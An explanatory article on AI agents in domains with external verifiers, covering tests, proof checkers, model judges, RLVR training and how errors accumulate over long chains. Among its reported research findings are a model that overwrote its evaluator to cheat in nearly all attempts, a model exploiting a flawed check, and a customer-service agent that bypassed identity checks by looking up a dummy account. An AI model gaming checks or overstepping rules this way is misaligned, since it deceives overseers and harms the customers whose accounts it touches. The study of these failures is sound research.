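# Autonomous AI agents in domains with strong external verifiers

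## What an external verifier is and how an agent uses one

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool such as a text editor or command line, and reading the result before choosing again. An external verifier is a procedure outside the model that accepts or rejects work by a fixed rule. Compilers, test suites, proof checkers and simulators with a pass criterion all qualify. Mathematics, software and chip design have many such verifiers. Agents in these fields can work for hours or weeks with little supervision because they can learn from a program rather than a person whether the last step worked.

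### A sorting function and its test

Suppose someone asks an agent for a Python function that sorts a list of integers. The agent writes a quicksort, which takes the first element as a pivot, puts the smaller elements to its left and the larger ones to its right, then sorts each side the same way. To test it, the agent uses Hypothesis, a Python library that generates random test inputs, 100 by default. For each list, the test compares the function's output with that of Python's built-in sort. The built-in sort is the reference implementation, an existing program whose outputs count as correct.

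The test fails, and the library reports the list [0, 0], for which the function returned [0]. The list that first exposed the fault may have been much longer, but Hypothesis shrinks a failing input to a smaller one that still fails. The cause is easy to find in such a small case. The second zero is neither smaller nor larger than the pivot, so the code dropped it. The agent changes "larger than" to "larger than or equal to", runs the test again, and all 100 lists pass.

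Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) describes the same cycle for the company's coding agent, which gathers context, acts, verifies the result, and repeats if needed. The agent checks its work using signals such as test results, runtime errors, and the output of type checkers and linters (programs that flag suspicious code).

The statement of what the work must satisfy is the specification. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the general form for a program f as

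∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

In words, for every input x that meets the precondition, the property P holds between the input and the program's output. For sorting, P requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the elements of the input, each as many times as before. A specification that checks only the order would accept the faulty quicksort. Naziri and colleagues give such a test and note that a quicksort that drops elements would pass it. The sample test on the front page of the Hypothesis documentation is a subtler example. It checks the order and compares the sets of elements before and after sorting. Sets ignore repetition, so [0, 0] and [0] count as equal, and the faulty function would pass this test too.

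A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes wrong work and a false rejection when it fails correct work. The Hypothesis tutorial has an example of a false rejection. A selection sort passes a test on lists of integers, then fails on [1.0, nan, 0] once the test also generates decimal numbers. The value nan ("not a number") stands for an undefined result and has no place in any ordering. Since the list has no correct order, the tutorial changes the test and not the code.

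A verifier is sound if it never accepts work that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects work that meets it. In *Soundness and Completeness*, an essay on program analysis, Meyer points out that either property is trivial to get alone, because a check that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Rice's theorem rules out an automatic analysis that is both for sufficiently interesting properties of programs. Meyer also warns that the two terms swap meanings when the aim changes. For example, Agentic-PBT, a prompt that directs a coding agent to find bugs with property tests, calls a test sound if it tries only inputs that the code expects. "Sound" there means free of false alarms, because the aim is to find bugs. When the aim is to identify correct work, a check that is free of false alarms is called complete.

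False alarms can be common. Agentic-PBT's developers ran it with the 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 Python modules, and it reported 984 failures as likely bugs. They reviewed 50, sampled from the 80% that a language model had ranked highest, and judged 28 to be real bugs. An agent that trusted every such report would spend much of its time repairing code that worked.

### Loud and silent failure

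A loud failure produces an unmistakable signal when it occurs. In a language with strict types, for example, the compiler rejects a program that adds a number to a piece of text and reports the line with the error. The program cannot run until the error is fixed.

A silent failure lets work continue as if nothing were wrong. Suppose a program that chooses the rope for a crane expects the load in pounds, and someone enters 2,000, meaning kilograms. The program returns a plausible diameter, but for a rope rated at less than half the real load. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), which proposes building checks into agents, uses the term "silent errors" for wrong answers that come with no sign that anything in the chain failed.

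Checks are useful to an agent largely because they reveal failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. The faulty quicksort returned an ordered list every time, so its error was not apparent until the test compared that list with another. Types that carry units could protect the crane program in the same way, because a value in kilograms would not compile where the code expects pounds. A check's coverage is the share of possible errors it can detect, and the rest still go unnoticed. A fixed rule "buys repeatability, not correctness", as Afoud and Wu put it, since it gives the same verdict every time whether or not that verdict is right.

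### Proofs, tests and simulations

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists proof checkers, compilers, interpreters and unit tests as ready-made verifiers for mathematics and code. In engineering, simulators also serve as verifiers. These verifiers differ mainly in how many cases a passing result covers.

Testing checks a program only on the inputs tried. If a fault shows on a fraction p of the inputs that a generator draws independently, n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that shows on one input in a hundred, 100 tests miss it about 37% of the time. The repaired quicksort still has a fault on inputs that its generator almost never produces. When a list is already sorted, the pivot is always the smallest element, so the function calls itself once for each element. Python by default stops a program at about a thousand nested calls, so a sorted list of 2,000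 numbers crashes the function. The function passed its test anyway because random test lists are mostly short and jumbled.

Proof checking covers all inputs, even when there are infinitely many. For example, a proof that quicksort works can use induction on the length of the list. It shows that the claim holds for the empty list, and that if the claim holds for all lists shorter than a given list, it holds for that list too. A type checker does something similar for much weaker claims, such as that no run of the program will ever add a number to text.

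A simulator tests a design only under the loads and conditions that someone chose to include. For example, it can apply virtual traffic to a bridge design and check whether any beam bends past a limit. If the model leaves out wind, the design can pass every run even though wind would bring the bridge down. The reliability of a pass also depends on the simulator's fidelity, which is how closely its results match those of the physical system.

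Checks also differ in which of their verdicts is reliable. Lecture slides from the University of Washington use "verification" for program analysis tools that report either that a program is right or that it might be wrong, and "linting" for tools that report either that it is wrong or that it might be right. Tests are like linters, because a failing input is solid evidence of a fault, provided the test itself is right, while a hundred passes leave room for doubt. With a proof checker, acceptance is the reliable verdict. A rejection shows only that this proof failed, and the theorem may still be true. An agent therefore has to respond differently to the two failures, since a failed test calls for a change to the code and a failed proof may call only for a better proof.

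Proof checking relies on a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq in which people or agents write statements and proofs as code. Users of Lean mostly write tactics, short commands that stand for many logical steps, and Lean turns them into a complete derivation called the proof term. The kernel, a small part of the program, then accepts or rejects the proof term by checking it against the rules of the logic. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that the tactics are never passed to the kernel. The search for a proof can therefore use any method, including AI. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) notes that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel will reject it. Users still have to rely on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the verdict to be reliable. *Trust*, a guide for Lean,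 lists the logic, the kernel, the operating system and the hardware, and for a compiled program the compiler as well. The trusted base also includes the specification and the model of the machine. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) points out that someone could exploit a bug in the kernel to prove a false statement. One defence is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different programmers. Lean has a public site for such kernels, where disagreements between them expose bugs.

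Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the kernel only has to check the proof it is given, not work out for itself whether a program is correct. The work of finding the proof falls to whoever must supply it, and the kernel does not accept a correct program without one. Even a quicksort that has been proved correct can crash on the sorted list of 2,000 numbers if the proof assumes a machine with no limit on nested calls.

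### Models as judges

Another way to check work is to ask a model whether the work is right, using either the model that did it or a different one. Afoud and Wu call a model in this role a judge, and a check written as ordinary program logic a gate. Judges can assess things that a gate can't, such as whether an argument in plain English has a gap, but their error rates vary a great deal. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one language model acting as verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). In a different test, a specialised model had only 2.0% false positives but rejected 39.2% of the correct responses.

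The best recent measurements come from *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes olympiad proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and uses only models to check them. The system reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with 30 points out of 42, so model judges can clearly support serious work. The team then audited several judging rules on 300 proofs, counting a proof as correct if a separate jury of three models gave it full marks.

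| Judging rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One general model, 8 of 8 votes | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Two specialised models, 12 of 16 votes | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Two specialised models, 14 of 16 votes | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Two specialised models, 16 of 16 votes | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The team chose the strictest rule because a false acceptance ends the search on a wrong proof, while a false rejection only delays it. But more votes do not help when every judge makes the same mistake. Three models judged one accepted proof eight times each, and all 24 verdicts gave it full marks, even though it rested on an invalid symmetry argument and an explicit counterexample refuted its conclusion. At the olympiad, the system's verifier and the outside jury both put the total at about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The difference came from two proofs that the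 official graders had given one point each. Shared mistakes could also affect the audit's percentages, because the jury whose verdicts were treated as correct also consisted of models.

Models also have trouble judging their own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own mathematics than in that of other models, and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the work of stronger models. Those models are old now, but *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same pattern at any level of ability: a model judging near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments or miss flaws in bad ones. Model judges also favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them, and an agent under pressure to pass could exploit these biases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore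 allows a model as checker only if there is a bound on its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the other side uses, a condition that a sound proof checker meets by construction.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Filling in a sudoku can take an hour, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. Each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9. The gap is wider for factorisation. Finding a factor of 8,616,460,799 by dividing by each prime in turn takes more than eight thousand divisions, but checking the answer, 89,681 × 96,079, takes one multiplication.

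A proof can also be harder to find than to check. A mathematician may spend years on dead ends, but none of them appear in the finished text, which a checker goes through one step at a time. *Trust but Verify* describes this division of labour for interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier. The prover must build the whole argument, while the verifier only confirms that each step is valid and follows from what came before.

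Solving a problem can take far more work than checking a solution because the number of possible solutions multiplies with each choice. Fifty yes-or-no choices allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, but a check has to examine only one. An agent can therefore be wrong on most of its attempts and still finish, as long as each check requires few resources and the verifier is sound. Verifier's law, the claim that AI learns to solve tasks more easily when their solutions are easier to verify, builds on this. Not every task is easier to check than to solve. Adding up a column of figures takes about as much work to check as to do, and a forecast of next year's sales can't be checked until the year is over.

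A verifier does not determine what should be checked. A program that checks only the 27 rows, columns and boxes of a sudoku will accept any valid grid, including one that does not match the digits printed in the puzzle. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes the same point for mathematics: Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. Avigad and colleagues give an example. If the definition of "mul" in a proof assistant is not multiplication, a correct proof that mul x y = mul y x does not establish that multiplication is commutative. Faulty specifications, like bugs in the checkers themselves, let wrong work pass.

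Letting a model make the choice does not remove the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which models translated requirements from plain language into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the meaning. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote the verifiers themselves, from the same information that a worker would have for solving the task. In all 36 configurations, the verifiers accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. Most of the false rejections in the analysed records came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task.

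## The properties that make a task domain suitable for autonomy

The AI researcher Jason Wei stated verifier's law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). According to the law, the more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train AI to solve it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

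- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is. The sum of two 900-digit numbers meets this condition, and the better of two short stories does not. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that where people disagree about what is right, no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate. It gives each answer one verdict, while people give several.
- Speed: a check takes seconds. Running a small program's tests is usually that fast. The benefits of a diet of only bison and broccoli, an example from Wei's essay, would take years to establish.
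- Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once. A developer can run a test suite on a thousand machines in parallel, but a country can try only one tax reform at a time.
- Low noise: the verdict closely follows the quality of the solution. Comparing a whole number with an answer key meets this condition. F1, a score for search questions, does not. It measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so "Treaty of Paris, 1763" scores 0.75 when the right answer is "Treaty of Paris, 1783". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, lists credit for the wrong words as this score's common failure.
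- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions. A speed benchmark ranks a program that takes two seconds above one that takes three. A proof checker rejects a proof with one gap just as it rejects a proof with twenty.

One problem that has all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can quickly check whether any hexagons in a proposed arrangement overlap and compute the outer hexagon's side length. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and builds on the ones that score best, has worked on this problem.

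People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing the check in advance. Reading an unfamiliar program for mistakes is tedious, but once someone has written tests with ample coverage, checking any new version takes moments. An answer key likewise makes it quick to check final answers in competition mathematics.

Wei's main evidence is the record of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Almost all of the past decade's popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions, and AI has solved most of them. But, as Wei acknowledges, hard-to-grade benchmarks rarely become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, adds that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically, and can therefore overstate or understate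 what AI does in practice. The explanation behind the law is more persuasive than the record. Neural networks learn fastest when training can take many steps and each step carries a strong signal.

### How training uses a check

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making behaviour that earned a reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an external verifier. *ReSyn* (2026), which automatically builds puzzles and verifiers for such training, describes one round:

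1. The training program picks a question and gives it to the model.
2. The model writes several answers. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that the answers that passed become more likely and the others less likely.

A common method for the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same question. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, *Checking the Checkers* gives the advantage of answer i as

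Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

Here std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight answers pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one of the eight passes, its advantage is about 2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. Training doesn't require worked solutions, because the check identifies which of the model's own attempts to reinforce.

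Training can tolerate a lot of error in the check if the errors are random. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the check accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap in average reward between right and wrong answers is then

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

*Checking the Checkers* reviews an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, leaving a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. When they flipped 50%, J was zero and the model learned nothing. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. On arithmetic tasks, a model trained with a check that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean check.

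The same check can often be used on an agent's work after training, since it needs only a task and a proposed solution. Developers could use the property test for quicksort to score thousands of samples during training, and an agent could later run it to see whether its function is ready. But this works only if the check can be run on the new task. *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a competition problem that a program can grade only with the answer key. An agent facing a new competition problem doesn't have the key, so it can't run the check that developers used in training.

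### Feedback during the work

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) sorts tasks into those an AI can check for itself, those only its developers can check during training, and those that are harder for anyone to check. Redwood Research judges that performance drops most between the first group and the second. An agent that can check its own work can write a test suite and keep improving its solution against it, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. This depends on the tests being easy to write and run, and on the agent being able to see from the results what to fix.

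Redwood Research estimated the effect by comparing time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the human working time needed for tasks that the AI completes half the time. For software tasks that were easy and cheap to check and needed few new ideas, Redwood estimated a horizon of between a month and several years in March 2026. This was around 20 times longer than for the more general tasks used by METR, an independent evaluator. These are one researcher's estimates, and ease of checking may not explain all of the difference. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Redwood's post argues that such tasks are also easy to divide and delegate, so their real horizon may be closer to a few days or a week.

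Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the most general version of the idea in *What's Easy Now?* (May 2026). He proposes that tasks with effective feedback will eventually become easy for coding agents, while the others will stay hard. He compares an agent to a circuit made of an amplifier and a multiplier. The amplifier adjusts its output until its two inputs match. One input is the incoming voltage, and the other is the output multiplied by itself, so the output settles at the square root of the incoming voltage. Neither component can compute a square root alone. Similarly, an unreliable model can produce reliable work when a loop keeps returning its errors to it.

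Brooker supports this with observations from practice. Agents write better code in Rust, a language whose compiler gives explicit errors, and are good at speeding up programs when a benchmark exists. They are weaker at software architecture, which people judge by taste, and at concurrent programs, where several processes run at once and a mistake may silently corrupt data.

Agents can already produce a decent website at the first attempt, while a storage engine, the part of a database that saves and retrieves data, is much harder for them. Based on the hypothesis, Brooker expects the storage engine to become the easier task. It has a fairly simple specification that programs can check, but only people can tell whether a website is easy to use, and people are slow and inconsistent. Wei, by contrast, uses a website as an example of something easy to verify, since anyone can quickly see whether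 it works. Both can be right, because one person can check a website quickly, but human checks don't scale to the thousands that training or a long run of revisions would need.

The hypothesis would be easier to test with a measure of feedback that doesn't depend on the results. Without one, it is easy to conclude that a task had effective feedback just because an agent succeeded at it. Brooker limits the claim about storage engines to moderately sized systems, and expects large distributed databases to remain difficult for the foreseeable future.

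### What unattended work needs

Verifier's law is about what developers can train AI to do. Leaving an agent alone with a task requires more, starting with a sound verifier, one that doesn't accept wrong solutions. Training averages over a huge number of verdicts, which is why Qwen2.5-7B could learn from a check that was wrong on 40% of questions. But an agent at work may stop the first time its solution passes, and if the check was wrong to accept it, the user receives wrong work. Developers can't assume that a check they write is sound. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, *Veritas* (2026) found that the official verifiers erred more often by accepting wrong solutions than by rejecting correct ones, while the reverse was true of verifiers written by AI.

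Completeness also matters, because an agent can't finish a task if the verifier rejects every correct solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of unsolved problems, each with its own verifier program. Epoch AI removed two of these problems in July 2026 because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

The check must also cover what the user cares about. Redwood Research had agents work on two software projects that would each take people between 3 and 30 years. The agents appeared to complete several months' worth of useful work, but the code was low quality. A test suite can check whether a program behaves correctly but not whether people will be able to maintain it.

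A check is more useful to an agent if it shows where an error is. Suppose a lock has six dials of ten digits each. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, someone can open the lock in at most 60 turns. Without the clicks, they may have to try up to a million combinations. An agent that learns only that its long program failed is in a similar position to someone whose lock doesn't click.

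A check that can run before the task ends limits how much work a mistake can spoil. An agent that builds a proof out of smaller results can check each one as it goes, and *Rethinking verifiability* suggests that agents create such checks for themselves. Early checks also make long tasks more likely to succeed, because the agent can retry a failed step instead of starting over.

The agent must not be able to change the check. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, prevents this by running the agent in one isolated container and a proof checker called Comparator in another. Comparator holds a trusted copy of each statement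 and accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement, or its negation, from permitted axioms. The agent therefore can't affect the verdict by tampering with anything in its own container.

Finally, an agent needs to be able to undo its actions. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file but can't recall a sent email or a completed payment. Trial and error is dangerous when an irreversible action can only be checked afterward. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives thalidomide as an example of such "shaky verification", because chemists could make the drug before biologists could establish its long-term effects. The paper's other example is the complex debt securities that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis.

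### Checkable problems that AI cannot solve

A reliable check does not guarantee that a model can solve the problem. The same proof checker is used for all 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, yet their difficulty varies enormously. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in the first runs, with each attempt limited to $300 and 72 hours, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000.

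Some of these failures may occur because the model must write its proof in Lean, which can take far more work than explaining it to a mathematician. An OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

Problems that today's models fail to solve may still be solved later. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The law allows for such delays, since it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. This makes the law hard to refute and of limited help for deciding whether to give an agent a particular task today.

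Training can get stuck on a problem because of how the advantage is calculated. If all the answers in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight answers contains a success less than 1% of the time. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 2,000 competition problems and found that it failed all 64 attempts on 147 of them. These problems contributed almost nothing to training until a teacher model offered guidance.

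Another approach is to train a model on problems at the edge of its ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) looks for these problems by sampling many answers to each candidate, trains the model on them, and then repeats the search with the improved model. The paper starts from the premise that ordinary RLVR often makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, without greatly extending the range of problems it can solve in many attempts.

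Even occasional correct answers may not be enough for a model to learn a task. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that many hard problems remained unlearnable even when some sampled answers were correct. The parameter changes for these problems had little in common with those for other problems, and additional training data did not fix this.

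A task can also look uncheckable because the attempts at it are so poor. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce an AI safety experiment. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but scoring the attempts against a list of 14 requirements showed steady progress from GPT-3.5 onward. The earliest models produced almost nothing that a check could grade. This is a single task with one person's list of requirements, but it shows how dividing a pass-or-fail task into parts can provide the continuous reward it lacks.

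### Improvement without a verifier

Models can also improve at tasks that no program can verify. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics problems, using a verifier that compared its answers with the correct ones, and another on open-ended conversation, using a reward model to score its responses. A reward model is trained on human preferences and scores responses without a reference answer.

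| Training | MATH-500 (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The verifier helped most on the hardest mathematics, but elsewhere the copy trained on conversation did about as well or much better. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already capture something about correct reasoning. Part of the gain may also come from abilities the model had before this training. In another study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, an earlier model in the Qwen family gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse.

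Creative writing is a harder test because it has no correct answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories. When they used absolute scores on a fixed list of criteria, the reward kept rising but the stories stopped getting better. They therefore had a frozen copy of the model compare pairs of stories written by the version in training, and added a new criterion every 100 steps, giving it half the total weight. Training then kept improving the model past 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

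Training of this kind is more fragile than training with a verifier. For example, when the reward is the model's own majority answer, long training on a large set of problems eventually makes the model worse. A small amount of external checking can prevent this. *Checking the Checkers* reports one experiment in which correct answers for a well-chosen 20% of the problems were enough.

AI can improve at a task that can't be verified, but verifiability is much closer to necessary for unattended work. A reward model can raise the average quality of a model's answers, but a high score doesn't establish that a particular answer is right. Motwani and colleagues needed human readers to confirm that the stories had improved.

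### A lemma and a reorganisation

Suppose an agent has to prove a lemma as part of a larger proof. The lemma, already written in Lean, states that quicksort neither loses nor duplicates an element when it divides a list around its pivot. A second agent has to plan and carry out the reorganisation of a 600-person company from product divisions into regional ones.

| Property | Proving the lemma | Reorganising the company |
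|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes: the rules of logic settle it | No: owners, managers and staff want different things |
| Speed | Yes: usually seconds | No: results take a year or more |
| Scalability | Yes: many attempts can run at once | No: there is only one company |
| Low noise | Yes: the same proof gets the same verdict | No: sales also depend on the economy and on competitors |
| Continuous reward | No: a proof passes or fails | Partly: profit and staff turnover are numbers, but may favour different plans |
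| Soundness | Yes, apart from bugs in the trusted base | No: a good year can follow a bad plan |
| Coverage | Complete for the statement, but not for whether it is the right statement | Low: morale and lost expertise are hard to measure |
| Errors that can be located | Yes: Lean reports the step that failed | Rarely: many things change at once |
| Checks before the end | Yes: after each step | Partly: budgets early, results much later |
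| Protection of the check | Yes: a separate container | Weak: the agent may help to choose or report the figures |
| Actions that can be undone | Yes: the agent deletes the attempt | Rarely: people who have left may not return |

The lemma clearly fails only one condition, continuous reward, which matters less for a short proof than for a long one. The reorganisation meets none of the conditions fully. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) places product strategy, a similar task, in the hardest of its four categories, where the work is new and its results are difficult to check. People must both specify what they want and judge the results, and they would still have to specify what they want even if the results could be checked perfectly.

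An agent could still do parts of the reorganisation on its own. A program can check that every employee has exactly one manager, that salaries fit the budget and that the schedule respects legal notice periods. A plan could pass all these checks and still separate two teams that need to work together every day.

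## How errors accumulate over long chains of action

Suppose an agent has to prove 100 lemmas, each relying on the one before, and it proves each correctly with probability 0.9. If the steps are independent, a chain of n steps that each succeed with probability p succeeds with probability

P(chain) = pⁿ

If each step in a chain succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. For p = 0.9 and n = 100, that is about one chance in 37,600. Small gains in per-step reliability greatly improve the odds. With the same 100 steps, the chain succeeds 37% of the time at p = 0.99 and 90% of the time at p = 0.999.

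If a perfect check follows every lemma, the agent can retry a failed lemma until it passes. At a 90% success rate per attempt, a chain of 100 lemmas then takes 100/0.9, or about 111 attempts on average. If the check covers only the finished proof and reports only pass or fail, the agent has to start again after each failure and needs an average of about 37,600 complete runs, or 3.8 million attempts at individual lemmas.

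The agent could also check its work every m steps. A block of m steps passes with probability pᵐ, so on average the agent needs 1/pᵐ tries at each block and n/pᵐ steps in total.

| Steps between checks | Average steps needed to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 111 |
| 5 | 169 |
| 10 | 287 |
| 20 | 823 |
| 50 | 19,400 |
| 100 | 3.8 million |

Checking every ten steps is enough to make the task practical. A check only at the end wastes less work than the last row indicates if its error messages locate the fault.

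### Checks that make mistakes

Let a be the probability that a check accepts a right step, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Of all attempts, a share pa are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted step is right is therefore

P(right given accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.9, a chain of 100 unchecked steps has about a one in 37,600 chance of being entirely right. A check that never rejects right work, but accepts wrong work with probability f, makes this far more likely. If f = 0.01, 99.89% of accepted steps are right, and a chain of 100 accepted steps is entirely right with probability 0.89. If f = 0.05, that probability drops to 0.57, so the agent treats the chain as finished when there is a 43% chance that something is wrong.

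Written as odds, the formula shows what the check contributes:

right : wrong = p/(1 − p) × a/f

The odds that an accepted result is correct depend on the agent's success rate at the task and on the accuracy of the check. A check that accepts every correct result and 5% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 20. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 180 to 1. On a hard task where the agent is right only 5% of the time, the same check raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 20 to 19, so nearly half of the results it accepts are wrong.

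The ratio a/f, the rate at which a check accepts correct steps divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, varied widely across the rules for judging olympiad proofs that Moshkov and colleagues audited. The three laxer rules multiplied the odds that an accepted proof was correct by only 2.4 to 2.7. Raising the threshold from 12 votes to 14 slightly lowered the ratio, because it reduced the acceptance of correct proofs by a larger proportion than the acceptance of wrong ones. Requiring all 16 votes raised the ratio to 17. A sound check has an f of zero, so every step it accepts is correct, however weak the agent is.

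Resampling, which means sampling solutions until one passes a check, raises the chance of getting an accepted solution. On a given task, it does not change the chance that an accepted solution is right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested resampling on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They drew at least 200 solutions per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, accepted those that passed the original unit tests, and ran the accepted solutions through much larger test suites. Weaker models' accepted solutions failed the larger suites more often. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, even with unlimited attempts.

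Stroebl and colleagues scored a right solution at 1 point, a wrong one at as low as -8, and giving up at 0. Even when attempts were free, the best limit on the number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. Solutions to easy problems usually pass within a few attempts, so a solution that first passes on the tenth is probably for a hard problem, where accepted solutions are least reliable. The models in the experiment are old, but the arithmetic still applies when people give better models harder problems. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from this conclusion because such checkers are sound.

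### The cost of checking

Suppose an agent must complete n steps, each correct with probability p, and checks its work every m steps, redoing those m steps if the check fails. If one check takes as much work as c steps, the expected total work is n(1 + c/m)/pᵐ steps. For n = 100, p = 0.9 and c = 10, that is about 1,220 steps when the agent checks after every step, 510 when it checks every five, and 570 when it checks every ten. An agent should therefore check very often when a check takes seconds, and less often when it requires an overnight simulation.

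False rejections increase the number of attempts an agent needs. A sound check that rejects half of all correct lemmas doubles the 111 attempts to 222. If the check also accepts 1% of wrong lemmas, the false rejections lower the probability that the whole chain is correct from 0.89 to 0.80, because each extra attempt is another chance to accept a wrong lemma. In the worst case, the check rejects every correct answer to some step, so an agent that keeps trying can get past that step only with a wrong answer.

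Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured such drawbacks on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at an airline and a shop. The agent changes bookings or orders for a simulated customer and must follow rules such as confirming the customer's identity. The researchers compared an agent working alone, an agent with a planner and a judge that reviewed every action before it took effect, and the same setup with the company's rules added to the judge's instructions. The judge returned rejected actions to the agent with a criticism, but after three rejections in a row the system let the last proposal through. A single model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, played all the roles, and the tests covered 2,970 episodes in total.

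The judge multiplied model calls by 1.6 to 2.2 and the amount of text processed by 2.0 to 2.8, with little benefit. On airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 22.7% of the time alone and 23.3% with the judge that had the rules, and nearly all of those successes broke at least one rule. In one episode, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345 and gained access to an account. The benchmark counted the task as a success because it checked only whether the final state of the database was correct.

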